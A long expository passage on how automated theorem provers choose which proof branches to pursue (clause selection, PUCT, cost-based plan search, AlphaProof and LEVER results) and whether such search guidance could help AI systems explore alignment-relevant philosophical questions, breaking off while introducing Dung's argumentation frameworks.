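# Choosing Which Arguments to Pursue: Proof-Search Guidance and AI Exploration of Philosophical Questions

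## The question and why it matters for alignment

Automated theorem provers are computer programs that search for mathematical proofs. At almost every point a prover has many possible next steps, most of which lead nowhere, so its success depends partly on choosing well among them. Proof-search guidance is the set of rules and trained models used to make those choices. Philosophers and AI systems working on philosophical questions face similar choices about which arguments to develop, which objections to answer and which lines of reasoning to drop. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, depends on several open philosophical questions, and it is unclear how much of the guidance developed for proofs would help with them.

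### A proof and a dispute

Consider the claim that if the square of a whole number n is even, then n is even. A direct attempt starts from n² = 2k for some whole number k and takes the square root, but nothing in the result, n = √(2k), shows that n is even. Another approach is to prove the equivalent statement that if n is odd, then n² is odd. If n = 2m + 1, then n² = 4m² + 4m + 1 = 2(2m² + 2m) + 1, which is odd. A third approach uses Euclid's lemma, which states that a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Since 2 is prime and divides n × n, it divides n. Someone with a little training quickly sees that the direct attempt is the poor one, but nothing in the statement shows this, so a program needs another source for that judgement.

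In proof search, a *goal* is a statement still to be proved, and a *branch* is one line of proof that the search could extend. *Search control* is the set of rules or learned models that determine which part of the search to work on next. A *proof checker* is a small trusted program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, which is written in a language exact enough for a computer to verify every step. Bad search control wastes time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass, because the checker examines the finished proof however the search found it.

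Joe Carlsmith mentions a small philosophical dispute as an example of how philosophers work (Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*). On a traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman sees that a clock that has always been reliable reads two, and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two in 1963.

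A defender of the analysis can insist that the woman does know, or can add a condition, for instance that the belief must not rest on anything false. That condition rules out the clock case as knowledge, because the woman falsely assumed that the clock was running. A more radical response is to give up defining knowledge in simpler terms. Each option creates further work. For example, the added condition does not seem to rule out the case of a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades. The driver does not seem to reason from any falsehood, yet many philosophers hesitate to say that the driver knows it is a barn.

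In philosophy, a goal is a claim still to be supported and a branch is a line of argument. As in proof search, one must choose what to try next, but philosophy has no checker to settle whether a finished branch succeeds. A program can verify the proof about odd numbers, but a philosopher who rejects the extra condition on knowledge and prefers to say that the woman knows the time has made no error that a program could detect.

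### Questions with no agreed method

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as *conceptual* if it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Their main contrast is with mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis was unproved when they wrote, but it was never a conceptual question in this sense, because mathematicians agreed on what would count as a proof. A question's difficulty therefore doesn't determine whether it is conceptual. Many empirical questions, such as whether a given chemical causes cancer, also fall outside the definition. Other subjects include both conceptual and formal questions. In the theory of voting, a logician can show that a set of axioms is inconsistent, but the question of which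 properties a voting rule ought to have is conceptual. This mixture helps anyone who wants to automate the work, since a program may be able to settle the formal parts.

The second half of the definition makes a search possible. Cooper and colleagues argue that an argument is easier to evaluate than a conclusion, especially when the evaluator can see it alongside existing claims and objections. They point out that few of the big philosophical debates have been settled, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important. Their dataset of expert-rated critiques relies on this premise.

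Three conceptual questions matter especially for alignment.

**Which decision theory should an AI follow?** A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions, given what an agent believes and wants. The leading theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is already inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, since players who do so almost always get the million dollars. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about which calculation should guide a rational agent. Other parties may be able to predict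 an AI system's choices by running copies of it before dealing with it, so an AI could face real situations like this more often than a person does. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs with the wrong approach to decision theory could have catastrophic effects in conflicts and negotiations.

**Do AI systems have moral status?** A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Deciding whether an AI system qualifies requires a view about which feature confers that status, such as consciousness or having preferences, and a way to tell whether the system has it. Cooper and colleagues list whether GPT-5 is conscious, along with free will and the truth of utilitarianism, among the matters on which nobody has the ground truth. A model's own testimony is weak evidence, because it has learned from human writing how conscious beings describe themselves. Wei Dai, a computer engineer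 who has long written about AI safety, comments in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that solving the problem of AI welfare may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. A wrong answer could lead people to mistreat a very large number of beings, or to make large sacrifices for machines that have no interests.

**How much authority does a passed evaluation justify?** Developers test a model before they let it act with less supervision, but how far the results justify trusting it in new circumstances is open to argument. Carlsmith notes that an AI's motivations must carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones on the first attempt that matters. Directly testing an argument that a future model will not kill everyone would mean running that risk. Someone therefore has to decide how closely a test must resemble deployment and how much doubt is tolerable. Indirect evidence can help more with this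 question than with the other two. As Carlsmith suggests, researchers can examine how well similar safety arguments held up in lower-stakes deployments.

### Why anyone would delegate such questions

People could try to handle all of this themselves. Carlsmith grants that they often can, because an AI that is unsure about a philosophical point may be able to ask, and many philosophical mistakes do little lasting harm. An AI also doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to classify killing people or lying about its motives as unacceptable. Carlsmith also rejects the idea that humanity must solve every deep question before it builds advanced AI.

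The argument for delegation starts from Carlsmith's view that one of philosophy's main jobs is to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. Machine-learning researchers would call this out-of-distribution generalization, meaning performance on inputs unlike those a system was trained on. His central example is manipulation. People recognize brainwashing as manipulative but are less sure about emotional rhetoric, and an AI that can predict human reactions in detail will face far stranger cases. It may be unable to consult anyone about them, either because the situation is too complicated for a human to understand or because there is no time. The AI may also foresee that two phrasings of its question would get opposite answers, so asking would already raise the problem of manipulation it wants help with.

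Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability eventually and worries more about the disposition. Better search guidance mostly affects capability. It might help AIs acquire that capability sooner, which Carlsmith agrees could matter for the early systems that help with safety research. But an AI that searches well through arguments could still act on other grounds.

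Another reason for delegation is the quantity of work involved. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) argues that philosophy suits AI at scale because its areas depend on one another. A question in metaphysics may depend on semantics, epistemology or physics, and few people can follow all the connections. AI agents could find relevant claims in distant debates, formalize published theories and use software to construct counterexamples. Strohmaier considers decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics among the most promising areas because they allow some verification. In other areas, he expects AI to help establish which positions can reach a rational equilibrium.

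This is a forecast. In October 2026, Strohmaier knew of no well-documented case in which an AI system had solved a philosophical problem, and the successes he cites come from mathematics and algorithm design. He also reports that models tend to dwell on minor technical points and have little sense of proportion. He expects results to improve with spending because there is always another counterexample to consider or angle to try. But the weakness he reports limits what scale can achieve, because a system that produces ten thousand objections, most of them sound but unimportant, still needs a way to find the dozen worth pursuing.

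### Will philosophical ability keep up?

Dai has argued for years that philosophical competence may fall behind other AI abilities. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with the hands in AI-generated pictures, which at the time were often deformed even in otherwise excellent images. Good training examples were scarce in both cases. But people could spot a deformed hand at a glance, take more photographs and rely on a sound understanding of anatomy, and none of these remedies is available for philosophy. Dai later added that AI had become much better at generating hands. This fits the comparison well, since fast feedback was available for hands.

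A worry about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, underlies this. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) recounts how puzzles about probability led Dai to decision theory, and how the question of where decision theory comes from then led to philosophy itself. Mathematics and science have at least rough formal models of their own reasoning. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealized procedure that predicts data by weighing every computable hypothesis and favouring the shorter ones. Philosophy has nothing similar. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai calls humanity's slow progress on such problems mysterious, and sees this lack of understanding as one reason people do not know how to repair their own philosophical failings. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists AI philosophical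 competence as necessary for AI-assisted safety research.

One reply is that philosophy is less special than Dai supposes. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) considers what follows from Williamson's view that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics, and that its methods overlap heavily with those of other sciences. If he is right, an AI that can use scientific methods should also be able to use philosophical ones. And if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, many AI instances could work on its subproblems in parallel. The post's author nevertheless thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

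In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI might gain philosophical knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence, as humans did. Evolution gave people a general capacity for reasoning, and some philosophical knowledge came with it, even though evolution did not select for correct views on Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people can recognize better philosophy than they can write, so they could train systems somewhat beyond their own level. The essay also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to build AIs that form beliefs in different ways, see which does best on questions with verifiable answers, and then ask it the unverifiable ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way of reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question, and that careful reflection may only make a system's beliefs consistent without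 correcting its mistaken starting points.

A critic who replied to Dai in 2023 argued instead that humans reason badly over long abstract chains without regular contact with reality. If the same is true of AIs, more thinking will not fix the problem, and a long unguided search could make it worse.

These positions conflict less than they first appear to. The abilities philosophy requires, such as drawing distinctions and constructing counterexamples, may be much the same as those needed in mathematics. Dai's stronger point is that a system can improve at proofs because a checker verifies its attempts, and having the same abilities would not provide that feedback in philosophy.

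### What a search needs before guidance can help

A search needs a set of moves. For the theorem about even numbers, the moves include restating the claim and applying a lemma, and a formal language specifies exactly when each is allowed. In the dispute about knowledge, a philosopher can reject a judgement about a case, add a condition, produce a new example or even redefine the question, and nobody has a complete list of the possible moves.

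An AI exploring philosophical questions needs some way to check whether a move or a finished line of argument succeeds. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but it cannot show, for example, that a driver who sees the one real barn among many façades doesn't know it is a barn. For ethics in particular, Carlsmith suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. In that case, a check would have to be based on what some group of people would endorse on reflection.

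The search has to choose among branches before most of them are finished, so it also needs a score that estimates how promising each one is. A prover's score can be trained on branches that ended in accepted proofs, but a score for philosophical arguments has to be trained on weaker evidence, such as expert ratings. It may then come to favour arguments that merely impress the raters.

Finally, the search needs a rule for stopping. A prover stops when the checker accepts a proof or the computing budget runs out. The debate about knowledge has no such end point, since someone can always add another condition to the definition and answer it with another counterexample. A stopping rule there must rest on a judgement about value, for example that the latest arguments no longer change anyone's confidence, or that the next hour would do more good on a different question.

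## How provers decide what to try next

A prover's search repeats five steps. It proposes a move, checks that the move is legal, scores the resulting position, chooses which position to work on next, and updates its earlier scores based on what it found. Provers differ in how much they rely on each step. Older designs mechanically generate every legal consequence and depend almost entirely on the choice of what to process next. Provers built on language models propose only a few moves that look promising, so much of the selection happens before any move is checked.

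### The given-clause loop

Saturation provers, such as Vampire and E, belong to the older family and remain among the strongest programs for ordinary first-order logic. To prove a conjecture, a saturation prover assumes it is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. The prover first rewrites the axioms and the negated conjecture as clauses, which are statements of the form "A or B or C".

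Suppose the axioms are that 12 is a multiple of 4, that adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another multiple of 4, and that every multiple of 4 is even. The conjecture is that 12 is even, so the prover adds the clause that 12 is not even. All four clauses start in a waiting set, usually called the passive set. In each round of the *given-clause loop*, the prover picks one clause from the waiting set and moves it to an active set. It then combines that clause with the active ones in every way the inference rules allow and adds the new consequences to the waiting set.

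The prover can reach the contradiction in four picks by taking the fact about 12, then the rule about evenness, then the new consequence that 12 is even, and finally the clause that 12 is not even. But if, early on, it picks the rule about adding 4, it derives that 16 is a multiple of 4. Picking that fact produces 20, and picking 20 produces 24. A prover that always took the newest clause could continue like this forever without ever picking the rule about evenness.

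On real problems the waiting set grows much faster than the active set, at a roughly quadratic rate according to *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021). A prover that processed the whole waiting set in every round would soon have too many consequences to handle. Taking one clause at a time allows a deeper and more focused search, but *Superposition as a logical glue* (2011) points out that the outcome becomes extremely sensitive to the rule for picking clauses.

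Provers usually choose clauses by age and weight, alternating between the two in a fixed ratio. Weight is roughly the number of symbols, and light clauses tend to be easier to turn into a contradiction. As *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) explains, the prover Prover9 by default uses a cycle of nine picks that includes taking the oldest available clause. Regularly taking the oldest clause makes the search *fair*, meaning that no clause waits forever. Fairness prevents the endless run of multiples of 4, but *ProofWatch* (2018) describes the existing heuristics as still quite bad, because most of the clauses they select turn out to be useless for the proof.

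A perfect selector would pick only clauses that appear in the eventual proof. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, observes that such a selector must be intractable to compute, since it would essentially remove the search from theorem proving. A practical selector has to balance the quality of each decision against the time it takes. Vampire can generate and evaluate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds, so a slow, accurate scorer may solve fewer problems than a fast, crude one. Suda therefore built a small neural network for Vampire that extends the use of clause age and weight. With it, Vampire solved 20% more unseen problems than with its default strategy in runs of about ten seconds.

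Suda's network gives each clause one score and never revises it during a run. This follows existing practice, since the best saturation provers mostly ignore how a search has developed when they pick the next clause. The sets of processed and unprocessed clauses are large, have no clear structure, and contain fragments of many possible proofs at once. Suda concludes that planning a proof is not currently workable for general-purpose saturation provers. To follow a plan, a prover would need to record which larger argument each step serves.

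### Ranking tactics in Lean

Proof assistants such as Lean, which most recent AI provers use, display the remaining goals and the hypotheses available for each. A tactic is a single command that transforms a goal, so the search works backwards from the theorem. To prove "P and Q", for example, one tactic replaces that goal with two new goals, P and Q. To prove that n is even whenever n² is, a prover can choose a tactic that restates the goal in terms of odd numbers or one that applies Euclid's lemma.

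A prover can't list every possible tactic the way a chess program lists every legal move, because a tactic is text that may contain an arbitrarily long formula. Instead, provers use a *policy*, a language model that takes the current goal and generates tactics that look likely to help. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or the new goals. The prover discards the failures and ranks the rest by the probability the policy assigned them.

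Different tactic texts can have the same effect, which complicates the ranking. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes Reap, an open-source prover that compares the goals left after each tactic. If two tactics lead to the same position, Reap keeps one branch and adds their probabilities. If a tactic leads back to a position already on the current path, Reap discards it. *Aristotle* (Harmonic team, 2025) explains that the model's probability for an exact string penalizes any step the model could write in several ways. The company Harmonic's prover, also called Aristotle, instead samples many proposals and ranks each distinct step by how often it appears.

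When several goals are open, a prover must choose which goal to work on as well as which tactic to apply. *Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems. The order of goals matters most when they share an unknown. To prove that some natural number x satisfies x − 2 = 0, a prover must both supply a number and prove the equation. If it supplies the number first, it can choose x = 5, which completes that goal but makes the equation false, so the branch fails. If it works on the equation first, the equation determines which number to supply. Reap and Aristotle handle this by splitting goals into separate branches only when the goals share no unknown.

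### Putting a value on an unfinished plan

Once a proof splits into subgoals, the prover must compare partly complete plans. The standard structure for this is an *AND/OR graph*. A goal is an OR node because any one successful plan proves it, and a plan, or decomposition, is an AND node because every subgoal in it needs a proof.

Each kind of node has its own rule for computing cost. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, state the rules as follows, where c is the cost of a link in the graph and V is the cost of finishing what lies below it:

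- V(plan) = the sum, over all its subgoals, of c + V(subgoal)
- V(goal) = the minimum, over all its plans, of c + V(plan)

A proved goal has V = 0, and a false goal has V = ∞. For open goals, the prover uses a predicted V.

A prover that prefers shorter proofs might have two plans for a theorem. Plan 1 takes 1 step and leaves two subgoals with estimated lengths of 3 and 4 steps, for a total of 8. Plan 2 takes 2 steps and leaves one subgoal with an estimated length of 5, for a total of 7. The theorem's value is the smaller total, 7, so the prover tries plan 2 first. It then finds that the subgoal takes 9 steps, which raises plan 2's total to 11. The theorem's value becomes 8, and the prover returns to plan 1.

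If the prover has already completed the subgoal in 9 steps, it has a valid proof of length 11. It can stop there if any proof will do, but it should continue with plan 1 if the aim is to find a short proof.

The example also shows why underestimates and overestimates have different consequences. The estimate for plan 2 was too low, and the search corrected it by following the plan. Had the estimate been too high, the prover might never have tried plan 2, and nothing would have corrected the error. AO\*, the classical algorithm for these graphs, is therefore guaranteed to find an optimal solution only if its estimates are never too high.

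Another reasonable rule is to value a set of subgoals by its longest branch alone, instead of adding the subgoals up. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that uses this rule. Plan 1 then comes to 1 + 4 = 5 and plan 2 still comes to 7, so AlphaProof would start with plan 1, which the sum ranked lower. Hubert and colleagues grant that a sum is more natural because it counts every tactic in the proof, but they prefer the longest branch because it encourages the system to divide a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

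When the same subgoal appears in several plans, the simple sum counts the work of proving it each time, although a proof needs to establish it only once. Jain and colleagues note that counting it once makes finding the proof that requires the least work NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their system counts the work for each shared subgoal toward one goal and ignores it elsewhere. This approximation is workable, but it can underestimate the work that some plans require.

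### Weighing promise against neglect

A prover that always expands the cheapest-looking plan relies heavily on its first estimates. Monte Carlo tree search reduces that dependence by giving some attention to branches that it has rarely visited. Many provers use a selection formula called PUCT, short for "predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees". In Reap, which appeared in November 2026, a tactic *a* available in state *s* gets the score

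PUCT(s, a) = γ^(−V(s,a) − 1) + c(N(s)) · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

and the search follows the tactic with the highest score.

The part before the plus sign measures how promising a tactic is. V(s,a) is a negative number whose size is the expected number of remaining steps, including *a* itself, so the exponent is the number of steps expected after *a*. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, for example, a tactic expected to leave two steps would score 0.81, and one expected to leave ten would score 0.35. These expectations come from a *value function*, a model that estimates how much work an unfinished branch still needs. A tactic that the search has not yet followed gets zero for this part.

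The term after the plus sign is a bonus for neglected tactics. P(s,a) is the policy's probability for the tactic, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s,a) is the number of visits to the tactic. A tactic's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows slightly each time the search visits another tactic from the same state. The factor c(N(s)) weights the bonus and grows logarithmically with N(s).

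Suppose the search has visited a state 16 times and c is 1.25. Tactic A has a probability of 0.5, nine visits and an expected ten steps left, so its score is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Tactic B has a probability of 0.2 but no visits, so its score is 0 + 1.00, and the search tries B. If two visits to B suggest that it would leave twenty steps, its score falls to about 0.48 while A's is 0.61, and the search returns to A. The two visits therefore support the initial preference for A.

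PUCT can choose only among tactics that the policy has already written, so Reap requests new ones from the policy as a state's visit count, N(s), grows. It makes a new request whenever the number of requests so far is at most C · N(s)^α, where C and α are constants. States that the search keeps returning to therefore get new tactics, and few requests go to states it rarely visits.

At an AND node the formula changes because the search must prove every subgoal rather than find one branch that works. Reap drops the subgoals it has already solved and replaces the measure of promise with 1 minus that measure, so the subgoal that seems to need the most work gets the highest score. If the hardest subgoal is false or too hard to prove, the whole plan fails and any work on the easy subgoals is wasted, so it makes sense to find out early. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares this to how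 human mathematicians often tackle the hardest part of a proof first.

After each visit, the prover passes the new estimate back up the tree. Reap gives an AND node the value of its hardest unsolved subgoal and an OR node an average over visits. When the tree marks the theorem as solved, Reap replays the chosen tactics from the start and submits the result to Lean's ordinary checking procedure. This check is necessary because a tactic can postpone an obligation without the tree recording it.

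Aristotle similarly follows the most promising action, then turns to the most difficult of the resulting states. It can also try to prove the negation of each goal. A successful disproof rules out that branch permanently, which is much stronger evidence against it than a long run of failed attempts.

### Learning from the cost of earlier attempts

Reap chooses one tactic at a time, but each move in LEVER, which Jain and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is a whole plan. A language model writes a proof of the current goal through a back-and-forth exchange with Lean, and may leave some large lemmas unproved. Lean checks that the goal follows from those lemmas, and each lemma becomes a subgoal with its own exchange. Cost here usually means the money that the prover spends on the language model.

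A model may produce a better plan if it attempts the same goal again, so LEVER has to allow for starting over as well as continuing. It gives every goal an extra option representing a plan that hasn't been written yet, with an estimate of the effort it would require. The search then runs in three stages.

1. **Selection.** LEVER starts at the theorem and follows the cheapest option at each goal and all the subgoals of each plan. When the cheapest option is a fresh plan, it marks that goal for work.
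2. **Expansion.** The language model writes a plan for the goal, Lean checks it, and a value function estimates the price of each new subgoal.
3. **Update.** The new costs pass up the graph through the sum and minimum rules, and they also change the estimated price of another fresh plan.

The update blends the original prediction V₀ with the costs v₁ to vₖ of the plans the model has produced so far:

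log V = (n · log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log vₖ) / (n + k)

The estimate uses logarithms because errors in cost tend to be multiplicative, such as guessing half or double the true amount. The prediction counts as much as n real attempts. Jain and colleagues set n to σ²/ρ², where σ is how much the cost varies when the model attempts the same goal repeatedly and ρ is how far the predictions typically miss. A poor predictor has a large ρ, so n is small and a few real attempts outweigh the prediction. With n = 1, a prediction of $0.10 followed by a plan that costs $0.40 gives a new estimate of $0.20. An attempt that fails outright supplies no cost to average, so LEVER raises the estimate by one σ on the logarithmic scale.

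Estimates this rough could make a search abandon plan after plan for savings that don't exist. LEVER therefore starts over only if finishing the current plan would cost more than 1.85 times the estimate for a fresh one. This factor, the *redraw margin*, corresponds to the normal variation between attempts. If a fresh plan would cost an estimated $0.20, LEVER keeps a plan with $0.35 of work left and replaces one with $0.40 left. It ignores money already spent on a plan, since no decision can recover it.

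Jain and colleagues give an example from the 1972 Putnam competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America. The value function estimated that proving the theorem would cost $0.72. The first plan left three subgoals with a combined estimate of $1.54, more than 1.85 times the estimate for the theorem, so LEVER dropped the plan without working on any of them. The second plan left two subgoals with a combined estimate of $0.91, and LEVER proved both. The whole run cost $1.75, which suggests that the estimates were imprecise. On held-out goals, the value function predicted the correct cost band only 34% of the time, although it came within one band 75% of the time.

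The main test used 80 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of 672 Putnam problems written in Lean. The baseline, an open-source agent from the company NearAI, led the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. It keeps the whole proof attempt and every message from Lean in a single long conversation, and has no separate program that selects branches. Both systems used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and could spend up to $3 per problem. LEVER solved 96.3% of the problems and the NearAI agent solved 80.0%. LEVER cost an average of $0.95 per problem and the baseline $1.44, counting each unsolved problem at the full $3.

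Better choice among plans may account for only a small part of this gap. Jain and colleagues credit the savings mainly to shorter contexts. The NearAI agent rereads its long history at every turn and used 42.0 million input tokens per problem, while LEVER gives each subgoal a smaller conversation and used 17.9 million. They also say that LEVER rarely rejects a plan on predictions alone, as it did in the 1972 problem. The gap also depends on pricing. At the prices actually charged, which included discounts for text the provider had already stored, the baseline solved 86.3% and LEVER's cost advantage shrank from 34% to 16%.

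Explicit values can also steer a search towards proofs with a particular quality. Jain and colleagues added a penalty for *topical impurity*, which counts how often a proof relies on theorems from outside its subject. On 20 problems, LEVER reduced impurity by 42% compared with the NearAI agent's original proofs. Asking that agent to rewrite its finished proofs reduced impurity by 33% at a higher cost, and instructing it to find pure proofs from the start increased impurity by 11%. The instruction came at the beginning of a long conversation and evidently had little effect on later choices, whereas LEVER's score was applied at every branch. Philosophers also care about more than whether an argument is valid, so this result may be more relevant to them than the savings.

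### Does explicit search still matter?

Capable language models can now work on a problem for hours, switching approaches within their own reasoning when one is failing. A separate program that keeps a graph and selects branches might therefore be unnecessary.

AlphaProof's network proposes tactics and estimates difficulty, and a tree search uses both. Hubert and colleagues found that with more training, the network needed far less search to reach a given success rate. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 search simulations, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more. More search still helped the final version, but it took large increases in computing. The table gives the share of problems solved at different amounts of computing per problem, measured in time on Google's TPU chips.

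| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Multiplying AlphaProof's search budget by 360 raised its solve rate by 10 to 12 percentage points. Larger gains then came from training the network on variations of the target problem, which improved its guidance on that specific problem. AlphaProof needed two to three days of this training for each of the three problems it solved at the 2024 IMO.

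Systems with and without an explicit tree search reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, so the results do not show that a prover needs one. Aristotle solved five of the six problems, using a dedicated solver for geometry and a step-by-step tree search inside a larger loop for the other four. In that loop, a language model wrote an informal proof, divided it into lemmas and translated them into Lean, and the tree search attempted each lemma. If the theorem remained unproved, the model kept the lemmas that had succeeded and revised the others. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes an entire formal proof and then repairs it, also reached the gold-medal standard. So did a general-purpose OpenAI model that, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

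Comparisons that hold the language model fixed are more informative. In *IneqAgent*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with and without tree search on 186 inequalities. Tree search raised the number solved only from 168 to 170, but it cut the average cost of a successful proof from 4.7 cents to 2.2. Their full system, which also has tools for exact algebra, compared best with a plain agent when the budget was small. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model and a limit of five cents, the full system solved 49% of the problems and the plain agent solved none. At a limit of one dollar the plain agent was ahead, and with no limit the two tied. With two of the other three models, the plain agent solved more when there was no limit.

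The NearAI agent fits this pattern. It lost to LEVER under a $3 limit, but its published run eventually solved all 672 PutnamBench problems, including one that took five and a half days. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, another example, solved decades-old mathematical problems for a few hundred dollars each, according to The Decoder. Its basic version has no shared search tree, only independent agents that revise their own proof sketches in response to Lean's error messages. These results suggest that explicit search mainly saves money. There is less evidence that it lets a strong model solve problems the model otherwise couldn't.

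Even in tree search, the model is starting to do more of the work. Wang and colleagues tracked how Reap's small model changed during training and found that its proofs used fewer tactics, each of which did more. The model increasingly introduced a useful intermediate claim and proved it in the same tactic. The tree therefore recorded fewer decisions, since the model made more of them before submitting a tactic.

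The largest published example of choosing branches is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at the same time proved that a fluid that starts at rest can develop infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Company executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

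OpenAI's account describes several decisions like those a search algorithm makes, though it mentions no search tree or numerical value function. The company gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. It also gave the agents some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents worked on one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and settled it in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so it moved agents there from the other Millennium Prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded.

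OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, which it later connected with the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. The company states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. However the dispute over credit is resolved, even a rumour of success can help guide a search, because it suggests that work in a particular area is more likely to succeed.

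The agents found their argument before any formal check, and another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. So during those 88 hours, agents and people chose what to pursue largely by judging unfinished arguments. This is encouraging for philosophy, where a search has only such judgement to guide it. But the Euler result gave OpenAI a solved neighbouring problem to base its decision on, and philosophers seldom have one.

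Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and that the average result took about three hours of computing. That average does not show how much computing went into problems the model failed to solve, so it is weak evidence of how well the model chose where to work. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI set up asked the company to release all the prompts and the agents' chains of thought. When a model chooses among branches inside its own reasoning, those texts are the only record of what it tried and why it stopped. An explicit search leaves a graph that other people can inspect and resume. Mathematicians can manage without such a graph because Lean checks the finished proof, but readers of a philosophical argument have more need to know which alternatives the system considered and dropped.

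## Turning a philosophical debate into a graph that can be searched

In a prover's graph, each plan supports a goal, and only a disproof counts against a goal. A graph of a philosophical debate needs another kind of link, because much of the debate consists of objections that weaken an argument without disproving its conclusion.

### Six moves

Six moves cover much of what philosophers do. The table illustrates them with the debate about whether knowledge is justified true belief.

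| Move | Change to the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support a claim | Adds an argument for the claim | A lucky guess is not knowledge, so knowledge requires more than true belief |
| Attack a premise | Adds an objection to an assumption | The woman's belief about the time was unjustified, because she should have checked a second clock |
| Attack an inference | Grants the premises and objects to the step from them to the conclusion | Most philosophers deny that she knows the time, but it does not follow that they are right |
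| Draw a distinction | Splits one claim into two | The driver may know that this is a barn without knowing how to tell barns from façades |
| Offer a counterexample | Adds a case that a general claim gets wrong | The stopped clock |
| Revise the thesis | Replaces a claim with a new version | Knowledge is justified true belief that rests on nothing false |

Supporting a claim is the move most like an ordinary tactic in Lean. A counterexample in mathematics refutes a general claim for good, but one in philosophy depends on a judgement about the case, which a defender can reject. Drawing a distinction or revising a claim changes the goal itself, whereas a prover may rewrite its own lemmas but must still prove the theorem the user supplied.

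### Working out which arguments survive

Once a graph contains objections, and objections to those objections, a search needs a rule for deciding which arguments stand. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed the standard one (Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*). An *abstract argumentation framework* is a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which. The framework ignores what the arguments contain. The rule uses four definitions:

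- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- The *characteristic function* F takes a set S and returns every argument that S defends.

The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. On a finite graph, a program can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops growing. The first round accepts the arguments that have no attackers, and each later round adds those that the accepted arguments defend.

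Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first person argues that the second's government is blocking negotiations because it doesn't recognize the first's government (*i₁*). The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognize the second's either, so it is blocking negotiations too (*a*). These two arguments attack each other. Since both have an attacker, F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty.

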